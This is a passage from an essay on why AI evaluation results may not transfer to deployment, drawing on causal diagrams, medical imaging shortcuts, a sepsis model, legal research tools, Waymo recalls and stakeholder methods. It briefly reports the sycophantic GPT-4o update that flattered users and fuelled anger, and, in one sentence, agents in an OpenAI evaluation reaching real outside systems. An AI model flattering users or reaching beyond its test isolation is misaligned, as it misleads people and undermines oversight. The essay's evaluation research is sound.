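*P<sub>T</sub>(Z | B)* = Σ<sub>d</sub> *P<sub>T</sub>(Z | D = d, B) P<sub>T</sub>(D = d | B)*.

The first study supplies the last term. The term before it is how often review fails on drafts from systems with that particular score, but the second study measured only *P<sub>T</sub>(Z | D)*, the average over all systems. We can substitute the average if *Z* is independent of *B* given *D* (*Z ⊥ B | D*), meaning that once we know whether a draft is defective, the benchmark score gives no further information about whether the memo will be defective. Without this independence, the prediction would be right only if the errors happened to cancel.

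In Reynolds's case, the condition does not hold. High-scoring systems mostly err by omitting an authority, which checking the draft's citations won't reveal, while low-scoring systems mostly invent citations, which any reviewer can catch. He gives no further figures, but a hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. In this example, two systems each draft 1,000 memos, and review never damages a sound draft.

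| | High-scoring system | Low-scoring system |
|---|---|---|
| Defective drafts | 100 | 400 |
| Defects caught in review | 60 | 390 |
| Defective memos predicted from the average | 10 | 40 |
| Actual defective memos | 40 | 10 |

Reviewers catch 450 of the 500 defects, or 90%. But the system with the better benchmark score ends up with four times as many defective memos as the other. A firm that requires that fewer than 3% of memos be defective would expect 1% from that system and get 4%.

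The type of defect is an effect modifier, meaning that the effect of interest, here the effect of review, differs in size or direction from one type to another. Comparing the fields of the two studies can't reveal this, because those fields match. Reynolds accepts that counting omitted authorities and invented citations as separate outcomes would expose the mismatch. But this works only if someone knows that reviewers handle the two differently and the original records kept them apart.

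Omissions are common enough in real products for this to matter in practice. Reynolds cites a 2025 evaluation by Magesh and colleagues in which a Thomson Reuters research tool gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of queries.

### The drain in the X-ray

An example from medical imaging shows how causal knowledge can identify the difference worth testing. A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air gets trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up on later X-rays. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) reports that Majkowska and colleagues found drains in more than 70% of the pneumothorax cases in their data. Their model's sensitivity, the share of real cases it detects, fell by 13.2% on images without a drain.

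This is serious because doctors insert a drain only after diagnosing the collapsed lung. A model that relies on drains is therefore detecting patients who have already been diagnosed. If the target claim is that the model will find cases doctors have missed, evaluators should test it on patients without drains.

Testing at another hospital might not reveal the problem, because a model that relies on drains will do well again if they are equally common there. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes related work by Olawale Salaudeen and Sanmi Koyejo on benchmarks that test models on data from new sources. On many of these benchmarks, the models that do best on familiar data also do best on the new data. Salaudeen and Koyejo argue that such benchmarks are poor at exposing shortcuts, because they don't include the change that would make a shortcut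 fail.

An evaluator without the causal account might also investigate the wrong difference. Earlier work had found that pneumothorax models performed differently on men and women. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reproduced a significant gap when chest drains appeared in the images at their natural rates. When the researchers balanced the images by drain, the gap was no longer significant. This suggests that drains caused much of the gap, though some of it may have remained. An evaluator working from a list of demographic groups would have found a real gap but might have responded by collecting more X-rays of women, which might not have closed it.

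Evaluators may know which variable matters but lack data that records it. CheXpert, a widely used set of chest X-rays, has no labels for drains. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) therefore trained a separate model to detect them and discarded the images with uncertain predictions. In a test on 60 images, that model ranked an image with a drain above one without a drain about 84% of the time, so some of the labels that were kept may be wrong.

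More recent work also finds this shortcut. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) examined MedCLIP, a model that links medical images with text. For images without a pneumothorax, MedCLIP's confidence that one was present was low overall but higher when the image showed a drain.

Once evaluators have chosen a difference, they may be able to simulate it. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) tested classifiers on counterfactual X-rays, which show how the same image might look if it came from a different scanner or a patient of the other sex. Performance changed in the same direction as it did on real images in every comparison between scanners and in 83% of those between sexes. However, the researchers chose scanner and sex themselves, so these results show only that the method can estimate the effect of a difference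 that someone already suspects.

### One shift with two possible causes

Data from a deployed system often show that something has changed but not why. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem using a model that predicts which customers of a music-streaming service will cancel. Engineers can't tell whether a prediction was right until more than a month later, so they watch the input data for signs of trouble.

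The same drop in recorded listening activity can have different causes. Customers may be listening less, in which case more of them will probably cancel. Or the software may have failed to match some customers to their listening records and entered zeros, even though their behaviour hasn't changed.

Leest and colleagues simulated both causes and tried two standard ways to estimate the model's current performance from older, labelled data. Importance weighting, like the transport formula, gives more weight to older customers who resemble the current ones, so it assumes that the population has changed. Optimal transport pairs current records with older ones and keeps the older outcomes, so it assumes that only the recording has changed. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1.

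| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The recording | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works when its causal assumption is true. When it is false, the method does worse than assuming that nothing has changed.

Their solution is to reproduce each change separately. Engineers check the software's logs to see how often the matching failed, then introduce failures at the same rate into older records whose outcomes they know. They reweight those records using only variables that the fault has not affected, run the model and score it. With missing data on the streaming service, this method's average error in estimating F1 was 6.8 points, compared with 9.9 for importance weighting and 15.7 for optimal transport. It was usually the best method across their datasets,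 but for loan defaults with missing data, assuming no change gave a slightly better estimate of F1.

In a twelve-week illustration with five faults, a fault's size was a poor guide to its importance. In week 6, the software failed to match a substantial share of customers to their profiles, yet fixing this would have helped little. Correcting a changed table of payment types would have helped the most.

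Leest and colleagues introduced the faults themselves, and in the main experiments they assumed that engineers had identified every one. When they hid some faults, the estimates became less accurate. In week 8 of the illustration, the model's performance fell sharply for a reason that none of the simulated faults explained, and the method missed it. The experiments used tabular data and did not test language models.

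### The extrapolator's circle

Critics of causal models point out that when evaluators leave a selection mark off a mechanism, they assume the mechanism is the same in deployment as in the test, and they need evidence for that assumption. If evaluators must study the deployment closely enough to know that every mechanism is the same, they could measure the outcome there and ignore the original test. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle.

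*Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of Steel's book on the subject, explains Steel's way out of the circle, comparative process tracing. Researchers compare only the stages where the two settings are likely to differ, preferably late stages that any earlier difference would have to pass through. Steel's example is aflatoxin, a mould toxin that causes cancer in rats but, in the experiments he discusses, not in mice. Giving it to people to see which animal they resemble would be unethical, so researchers compared how each species processes it. The first phase was similar in all three, but in the second phase mice neutralised the toxin very effectively, whereas rats and humans did not. The rat was therefore the better guide, and researchers did not have to trace the whole process in humans.

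Khosrowi replies that this was an unusually favourable case. People had already been exposed to aflatoxin, and those exposed had higher rates of liver cancer, so researchers were explaining an effect they had already observed. Policymakers usually want to predict the effect of something new. Free bed nets may have reduced malaria in one region because people hung them over their beds. In a region where nobody has received a net, researchers cannot tell from statistics whether people would do the same or use the nets for fishing. Khosrowi suggests testing the insecticide on local mosquitoes and asking residents what they would do with a net. He warns that their answers may be unreliable, but thinks such evidence is better than hoping the two regions are alike.

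AI evaluators are often better placed than the bed-net planners to check an assumption without already having the answer. The second law firm can run the assistant on old requests before any lawyer relies on it. Errors in the search or the model should show up in the drafts, which makes them the kind of late stage that Steel recommends comparing. Fifty drafts are too few to distinguish a 2% defect rate from a 4% one, but enough to reveal that the search misses a third of the controlling cases. This works less well for human behaviour, because old requests can't show how carefully lawyers will review drafts after three months of seeing almost only sound ones.

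### Support factors

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has a different worry, that a cause may work through different processes in different places. "Causal principles are not universal," she and Jeremy Hardie write in a passage quoted in *Causal inference and random trials* (2013). A selection diagram normally assumes that both settings share the same arrows. Pearl and Bareinboim allow some exceptions, but not a case in which cause and effect are reversed.

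In *Does this policy work here?*, Cartwright, Munro and Kelters (2025) use a tax on sugary drinks to illustrate the problem. A higher price reduces purchases only if other conditions, which they call support factors, are in place. For example, shoppers must notice the increase and mind it enough to give up the drink. In Barbados, the government presented the tax as a health measure, so the increase might also have worked by reminding people of the health warnings. This would require different support factors, because shoppers must care about their health and connect the price with the tax. A causal model with only an arrow from "price" to "purchases" would not distinguish these two mechanisms.

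Cartwright and her co-authors also look for derailers (which stop a cause from working), detractors (which weaken it), and safeguards against both. In the study behind their example, one detractor was that manufacturers found cheaper ways to make the drinks, so they didn't need to raise prices as much.

The law firm could examine its review step in the same way. Review removes defects only if the lawyer has time, can search the database herself and believes that a polished draft may be wrong. A filing deadline could derail the review. A rule that no memo leaves without a fresh search for recent cases would be a safeguard. A selection diagram can include each of these as a variable, but someone has to find the variables first, and Cartwright and colleagues insist that there is "no alternative but to look to your setting itself". They note that people usually run randomised trials because they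 don't know which other factors matter, so the trial's report is unlikely to list them.

### Where the marks come from

The analyst chooses the selection marks, and no calculation will add one that she has left out. Pearl and Bareinboim concede that their method assumes she knows, at least roughly, where the two settings may differ. They reply that any causal conclusion from observational data requires similar knowledge, and that a diagram at least lets others see the assumptions, dispute them, and check how much the conclusion depends on each.

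This justifies drawing the diagram, but not trusting it. An analyst can partly protect herself by adding a mark whenever she is unsure about a step, though she then has to measure more. But she can't mark a step she never thought to include, and with language models nobody can yet draw most of the steps between the request and the answer. Treating the model as a single box avoids this difficulty, but then the diagram can't explain why a change in wording or file names should alter the output.

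A causal diagram can omit even familiar mechanisms. Radiologists know that a chest drain is inserted after a pneumothorax is diagnosed. Yet *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* lists five papers on detecting the condition, published between 2017 and 2019, and reports that most earlier work had not considered the effect of drains. Checking for drains became standard only after researchers had seen models fail on x-rays without them.

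## Finding differences from past failures

The chest drain example is a good reason to start with records of failure. Evaluators can learn from a radiologist or a causal diagram why a difference might matter, but a failure proves that it did matter at least once. Later evaluators can also learn this with little effort, because somebody else has already made the mistake.

Failures can also correct evaluators' beliefs about the test. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation reached real outside systems. Evaluators had assumed that the test, unlike deployment, was isolated from such systems, but this difference did not exist.

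However, this proof concerns only one system in one place. To use it elsewhere, an evaluator has to turn the failure into a more general question.

### A sepsis alarm

Epic Systems supplies American hospitals with patient-record software and a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

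In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Hundreds of hospitals already had the model. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

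Epic's tests differed from Michigan's in several ways. Epic developed the model on records from three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic identified sepsis partly from billing codes, whereas Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria. The model's inputs also included antibiotic orders, which doctors place when they already suspect an infection.

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model. Epic changed the definition of when sepsis begins, made the model rely less on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, later found that the original model's scores from before doctors had ordered a blood culture were little better than chance. None of these figures predicts how a current sepsis model will perform, but evaluators can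 still draw questions from the episode.

### From one failure to a general entry

To draw a general entry from the sepsis case, an evaluator first looks for a condition that was present when the system failed but not in the original test. At Michigan, the candidates include the patients, the definition of sepsis, and when a prediction counts. She can check a candidate by changing only that condition, for example by scoring the same patients before and after the first treatment order.

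She then has to describe the condition generally enough that it will apply to other cases. "Does the model use antibiotic orders?" is too narrow because it applies only to infections. "Is the input data appropriate?" is too broad because it gives evaluators nothing specific to check. "Does the input contain signs that a professional has already found the answer?" is about right. It also covers the chest drain, and would cover a fraud model whose input includes whether an inspector has opened a file.

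Finally, she writes a test. Here she could remove those signs, or use only cases from before they appear, and measure how much performance falls.

UL 4600, a safety standard for automated vehicles first published in 2020, contains long lists of such entries. It calls for an assurance case rather than a driving exam. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for its stated use. Each requirement comes with prompts, which are topics the argument should address, such as unusual road users and changes in traffic rules. Some prompts are compulsory, a developer may skip others only by giving a reason, and the rest are suggestions. Philip Koopman, the engineer who led the drafting, calls them "did you think of that?" lists. They draw on engineers' experience as well as on failures. The standard also calls for developers to keep monitoring their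 vehicles on the road and to update the argument when something surprises them.

Public databases of AI incidents are of limited use for finding these differences. The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, was modeled on aviation accident records, but it depends mostly on news reports. An entry usually gives the date, the harm, the people affected, and the alleged developer and deployer. It seldom gives the software version, the settings, the tests the developer had run, or the number of similar cases that went well. An evaluator can learn that a chatbot gave dangerous advice, but often not which condition was missing from its tests.

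### Legal research tools

An evaluation can produce a much better record of failure than a news report. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) tested three products that search a legal database and then write an answer. Their makers had advertised them in strong terms, with LexisNexis promising "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The researchers registered 202 queries in advance, ran them between March and May 2024, and checked the answers by hand.

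An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research did so on a third. Ask Practical Law AI also gave incomplete answers to 62% of queries, where it refused, answered something irrelevant or cited no authority.

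The LexisNexis promise could be true only in that the links led to real documents. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about the notable opinions of Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it returned a real opinion by another judge, probably because the search matched the name of the plaintiff, William Luther.

The kinds of error are more useful to the Ontario firm than the error rates. The last column below gives a test the firm could write for each kind.

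| What a tool did | Why checking that citations exist would miss it | A test for the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Stated the opposite of what a court had held | The case is real | Ask for the holdings of known employment cases, including reversals on appeal |
| Took a litigant's argument for the court's view | The passage is in the judgment | Use judgments that describe a losing argument at length |
| Treated an overruled case as good law | The link leads to the case that overruled it | Ask about clauses that were valid until an appeal court changed the rule |
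| Stated a rule from an overruled case without citing it | There is no citation to check | Count the legal propositions that have no source |
| Refused, or cited no authority | There may be no citation to check | See whether the database holds the controlling authority for past requests |

The fourth error may have come from a safety feature. Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw's tool wrote its text first and then suppressed citations to cases that Westlaw had flagged as bad law, which hid the statements most likely to be wrong. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers because it searched only articles by the company's own lawyers, not cases and statutes, so a better language model might not have helped much.

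Reynolds treats the incomplete answers as examples of omission, the failure he worries about in the firm's memos. The comparison is imperfect, because a lawyer can at least see that a tool has refused or cited nothing. Magesh and colleagues also counted a partly correct answer as correct even if it did not fully address the question, so some answers with omissions could have been rated accurate.

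The study also shows that a failure found in one kind of system may not occur in another. Earlier work had found that general chatbots tend to accept a user's mistaken premise, so the researchers included 22 queries with false premises. The tools were more accurate on these than on any other type of query, although the scoring was lenient, since a tool got credit for reporting that it had found no relevant sources.

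LexisNexis had already released a second version of its product when the paper appeared, and all three rates are now old. Reynolds uses the findings to identify a plausible defeater and an outcome that the firm should record, and they remain useful for both purposes after a version change. He does not use the rates to estimate the firm's defect rate.

### An update that users liked

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company's tests had missed.

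The update had passed several kinds of review. It scored well on fixed sets of test prompts. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of real users, people seemed to like it. Safety tests concentrated on malicious users and on high-stakes topics such as suicide. Some of the staff who tried the model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update based on the other results.

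At least four differences between these tests and real use are visible in OpenAI's explanations:

- **Outcome.** The A/B test measured whether people liked the answers, which is a poor measure of sycophancy because people often like agreement.
- **Time.** A forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes OpenAI's earlier statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.
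- **Use.** People had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI had seen less of a year before.
- **Combination.** The update joined several changes, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial separately.

Each of these suggests a test. An evaluator could ask the same question with and without the user's opinion and see whether the answer moves towards that opinion. She could also run conversations of many turns with the memory feature on, include requests for personal advice, and repeat all of these tests on the finished update after testing its parts.

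OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before the release, and its researchers were already studying related problems, but the failure made it more willing to act on what it knew. OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its review and committed to blocking releases over such behaviour even when the A/B results are good. A less obvious advantage of past failures is that they push developers to act on known differences, because a public withdrawal is harder to overrule than a tester's sense that something is off.

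### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's driverless cars had trouble with closed freeway lanes three times in 2026, and the company made changes after each of the first two episodes. It describes those two in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

In six incidents in Phoenix in April, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had better information about closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo stopped freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software to recognise construction zones better, prioritise them over other hazards and slow down when one might be present.

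*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on November 5. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on November 11. The state's motor vehicle department said the incidents followed the "prior restrictions and corrective actions" of May, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo told Fortune that there were no injuries or collisions.

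An entry based only on the Phoenix incidents, such as "ramp-closure signs", would have been too narrow to predict the cones in May. "Freeway construction zones" would have covered both the May incident and the one in Burlingame, and Waymo was clearly working on these zones by the summer. The cars still failed in November, so having the right entry on a list is not evidence that the system now passes it. That entry also doesn't cover roads that the Highway Patrol closes without cones. A better one might be "Does the car keep out of a temporarily closed lane, however the closure is marked?"

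An older recall shows how much an evaluator's wording of a past failure can affect what they test next. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that cars stopped for a school bus sometimes set off before the bus had switched off its flashing lights or folded away its stop arm. Almost a year later, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over the closed lanes and over cars that had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). The school bus and hand signal faults may have different causes, but an evaluator who recorded the first as "Does the car stay stopped until whoever stopped it lets it go?" would have had a reason to test police officers next, while one who recorded it as "school buses" would not.

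### Objections and replies

Critics of this approach can point out that a cause looks obvious only after the failure. Every failure happens under many conditions that the test lacked, and investigators may blame the most vivid one. OpenAI said only that each of its changes "may have played a part". In its filing, Waymo attributed the May incidents to cars that gave other hazards too much priority "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone, which are different faults.

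Defenders reply that an explanation can be tested. Waymo could show a car a coned-off lane on an otherwise empty road to test recognition, then add a hazard in the open lane to test priority. Evaluators of software can often rerun the failing version with one condition changed, which plane crash investigators can't do. This is a good reply when somebody does the rerun, but outsiders usually can't and may have only the developer's account.

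Failure records also tend to lack a denominator, the number of occasions on which the system could have failed. The three episodes add up to 16 known incursions, but without knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly, nobody can tell whether the summer's software made incursions less frequent. Crash data do have a denominator, miles driven. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. The advantage varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). But crash rates leave out cars that enter a construction zone without hitting anything.

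The defenders answer that one failure is enough to justify a test, and the test then measures how often the failure occurs, as it did with the 202 legal queries. They are right about whether a difference belongs on the list, but their answer doesn't help an evaluator with forty listed differences and time to test five decide which to choose.

A more serious problem is that no record of past failures can include a condition that no system has yet met. Passengers in California could not take a Waymo on the freeway until November 2025, and requests for personal advice became common only after ChatGPT was widely used. Past successes also become less informative as systems change. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that constant changes to Waymo's software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles that earlier versions drove.

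Defenders of this method say that new conditions are often old ones in a new form, and the school bus and police officer examples support that claim. But the method works only if someone has already described past failures at the right level of generality, and nobody can be sure of that until the next failure. Evaluators can sometimes use incident counts to estimate how many types of failure remain unseen, but not to identify those types.

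Finally, most failures never reach a public record. Companies have little reason to publicise them, and outsiders may not be able to look for them. Thomson Reuters refused Magesh and colleagues access to Westlaw's tool three times and granted it only after they had released their first results. Defenders answer that regulators can require reports, as they do for vehicle recalls, and that an incomplete list can still be useful. They can also point to evaluations like the legal evaluation by Magesh and colleagues, which find failures without relying on reports.

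These replies help least with small failures that someone fixes without reporting. When a lawyer at the Ontario firm notices a missing case, she adds it to the memo and moves on. No journalist or regulator will hear about it, and the developer probably won't either. The firm could log such corrections, but field studies with staff may also be necessary, because people who fix the same fault every day can stop thinking of it as a failure.

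## Finding differences by asking users, operators and affected people

People who use a system, run it or are affected by its decisions, such as the lawyer who corrects the assistant's memos, encounter conditions that testers can't see from outside. Some evaluators therefore consult these people before deciding what to test.

Local staff could have pointed out an important difference in a case from medicine, described in *The TRANSFER Approach for assessing the transferability of systematic review findings* (Munthe-Kaas, Nøkleby and colleagues, 2020). In 2006, a review of trials concluded that women about to give birth prematurely should almost always receive corticosteroids. A trial published in 2015 then increased the use of these drugs in six low- and middle-income countries. Deaths among low-birthweight babies did not fall, and deaths among all newborns rose. One possible explanation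 is that the earlier trials took place in hospitals with intensive care for newborns, which most of the small babies in the later trial could not get. Staff in those countries would have known whether their hospitals provided it.

### Observation, interviews and joint scoping

The most direct method is to watch people work. At the law firm, an evaluator could sit beside a lawyer through several real requests without correcting her. He would note what she types, what she leaves out, where she waits and what she fixes by hand afterwards. He would then compare his notes with the test description. If she pastes in one clause but every test question came with a full contract, he has found a candidate difference.

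Interviews work best soon after the observation, when the evaluator can ask about particular moments. He will probably learn more by asking "Why did you run that search again?" than "Does the assistant work well?", because people can like a tool that doesn't help them. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Abaluck and colleagues in which health workers had a language model's help. The workers reconsidered their diagnoses and thought the notes written with the model were better, but they became no better at deciding which patients needed a test.

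In joint scoping, the tester and the deploying organisation meet before anyone writes a test and agree on who will use the system, for what, and which failures would matter. Raman and colleagues propose a form, the BenchmarkCard, for part of this work. The benchmark's designers fill in facts about it once, such as who wrote the examples and whether each one contains all the information needed to answer. The deploying organisation then marks whether each fact also holds in its own setting. Raman and colleagues haven't yet tested whether the cards help.

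Singapore has tried joint scoping on a larger scale. In its Global AI Assurance Pilot of 2025, the AI Verify Foundation paired 17 organisations that were deploying generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The first lesson it published was to "test what matters", since an application's context determines which risks are worth testing for. Another was not to expect suitable test data to be available already, and the pairs had to put effort into creating it. The arrangement gives the deploying organisation a say from the start, but patients or customers have a say only if that organisation brings them in.

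### The TRANSFER approach

Health researchers have a more formal procedure. A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question and combines their results. The people who commission one often doubt that the answer applies to them. Some who commissioned reviews from the Norwegian Institute of Public Health complained about studies from very different places. One group wanted to exclude every study from outside Scandinavia, although there was no clear evidence that the intervention worked differently elsewhere.

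Munthe-Kaas and colleagues developed the TRANSFER approach in response. Before looking at the evidence, reviewers ask stakeholders, meaning anyone with an interest in the findings, to name the factors that could change an effect. The approach has seven stages, which Munthe-Kaas and colleagues illustrate with a review of whether free housing helps homeless people with mental health problems in Norway. They based the example on a real review but adapted its details.

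In the first stage, somebody establishes that a review is needed. In the second, reviewers and stakeholders agree on the question and use a conversation guide to find factors that might make the effect different in Norway. They keep only the three to five most important factors. In the example, they chose how long people had been homeless, the quality of ordinary housing services and the climate.

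Each factor comes with a prediction. People who have been homeless for a long time may respond less, and free housing may add less where ordinary services are already good. In a cold country, people may stay in any housing they get because of the weather. The reviewers treated these predictions as hypotheses and searched for evidence. They found support for the first two but none for the one about climate, which they still kept as a factor. They also recorded that Norway had long spells of homelessness, good services and very cold winters.

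In the third stage, the reviewers carry out the review and extract data on these factors along with the results. In the fourth, they compare the studies with the situation in Norway. Of the ten studies in the example, four involved people who had been homeless for more than six months and four took place where ordinary services were good, but only two met both conditions. All ten came from places with cold seasons, so climate was not a difference.

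In the fifth stage, the reviewers check whether results vary with each factor and rate their concerns about applying each finding to Norway as none, minor, moderate or serious. In the sixth, they include these concerns in a standard rating of how certain the evidence is, and in the seventh, they discuss the concerns with the stakeholders.

The law firm could use most of this procedure. Its lawyers might name incomplete requests as a factor and predict that the assistant will do worse on them. The evaluator would then check how many of the benchmark's questions were incomplete. If none were, the firm couldn't use the benchmark to check the prediction and would have to run its own test.

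The main advantage over an ordinary discussion is that reviewers think about context earlier. Those who leave it until the end may find that they never collected the data they need, and they tend to fall back on features that are easy to look up, such as the country or the participants' ages.

### A trial with 1,298 members of the public

A randomised trial of medical chatbots shows how much the user can matter. Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford published it in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. Doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios, including a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who is constantly out of breath. The researchers assigned 1,298 people in the UK to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

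Participants had to say which condition might explain the symptoms and what to do about it, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The figures come from Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) and heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
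|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | About 43% |

People with a chatbot were worse at identifying conditions than people without one, and no better at deciding what to do. A test of medical knowledge would not have predicted this. The models' scores on medical exam questions were higher than the users' results in 26 of 30 comparisons. In some cases the exam score was above 80% and the users' result was below 20%.

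The researchers inspected 30 of the conversations by hand and found that participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models sometimes gave misleading answers. The models still named at least one relevant condition in 65% to 73% of cases, according to heise online, but participants often did not adopt it. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* adds that users struggled to tell good advice from bad when a reply contained both, and that small changes in a question could produce very different answers.

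Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg told heise online that the figure for the models alone is somewhat misleading, because people with experience of language models probably wrote those queries. Her objection is fair if someone uses the gap to blame the public. But an evaluator testing the claim that chatbots will help the public needs to know how an expert's queries differ from a patient's. Raman and colleagues later divided the gap among several assumptions and attributed about half of it to assumptions that no benchmark could test.

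The participants were also acting out a scenario, not describing their own symptoms. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) raises the question of whether people have the same trouble giving context about their own concerns. A person who is actually ill can answer questions that the scenario didn't cover, but may be too frightened or tired to read a long reply.

Those three models are old now, but newer ones can make a related mistake. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested one model each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in July 2026 on four scripted cases with vague openings. In 9 of 12 runs, the model gave self-care advice in its first reply, before the patient had answered any questions. In one case, the patient wrote that he was vomiting and suspected food poisoning. None of the newer models asked about chronic illness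 or medication in its first reply. The patient later revealed that he had diabetes and had skipped his insulin.

When a short instruction told the models to ask questions first, they gave no early advice in any of the 12 runs. Even then, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication in its first reply. Four cases, each run once per model, are too few to show much about how common the problem is. But the results suggest a test that any triage nurse could have proposed, because triage nurses know that patients leave out facts they don't realise are important.

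More realistic messages can also raise scores. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) re-examined a finding that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. Across 17 scenarios and five leading models, messages written the way patients write raised accuracy by 6.4 points compared with the original test's constrained format. Making the model choose from options labelled A to D caused many of the errors in susceptible cases. A patient could have told the testers that she would never ask a question in that format, but she probably couldn't have told them whether it raised or lowered the model's score.

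### Eleven clinics in Thailand

Google had developed a system that checks eye photographs for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can blind people with diabetes. Researchers had already tested the system on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. The country and programme matched the planned use, but all the images were gradable, meaning clear enough to assess.

Google's researchers then observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics to see how the clinics would use the system (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020, *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*). The visits continued over eight months (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). The nurses took the photographs themselves, and the lighting varied from clinic to clinic. Some images were blurred or had dark areas. The system rejected some of these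 as ungradable, and occasionally a nurse or doctor disagreed.

Under the original protocol, patients whose images were rejected were automatically referred to an ophthalmologist, which could mean a long journey, a missed day of work and worry about a disease they might not have. After seeing this, the researchers changed the protocol so that eye specialists first reviewed the image alongside the patient's medical records. The researchers also found during their visits that nurses could identify a positive result immediately and refer the patient sooner.

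An accuracy score on gradable images doesn't capture any of this. The lighting is a difference in conditions, and the unnecessary journey is an outcome that the earlier test did not measure. Both were part of the nurses' daily work, though they would not have been obvious to someone who knew only the algorithm.

The system has since been used much more widely. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) studied its use in Thailand's national programme in *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*. The system detected 91.4% of cases that threatened the patient's sight, compared with 84.8% for retina specialists, and both were right about roughly 95% of the patients without such disease. They still advised anyone introducing such a system to consider workflows and surroundings. In October 2024, Google reported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide and said it was licensing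 the model to partners in India and Thailand. Jackie Wang (2025), Google's country director in Thailand, announced a plan with the company Perceptra for about 1 million screenings there over ten years. Nobody knows how much the visits contributed to this success, because no comparable programme went ahead without them.

### Whom to ask and which groups to score separately

The answers depend on who is in the room. Munthe-Kaas, Nøkleby and Rosenbaum (2022), in *User experiences of structured stakeholder engagement to consider transferability*, gave the TRANSFER conversation guide to four groups with 17 participants in total. Three of the groups discussed the same question, whether programmes that move lone parents from welfare into work affect their health. These are the factors they prioritised:

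| Group | Factors it prioritised |
|---|---|
| 1 | Stigma attached to welfare; who runs the programme; usual care (discussed repeatedly) |
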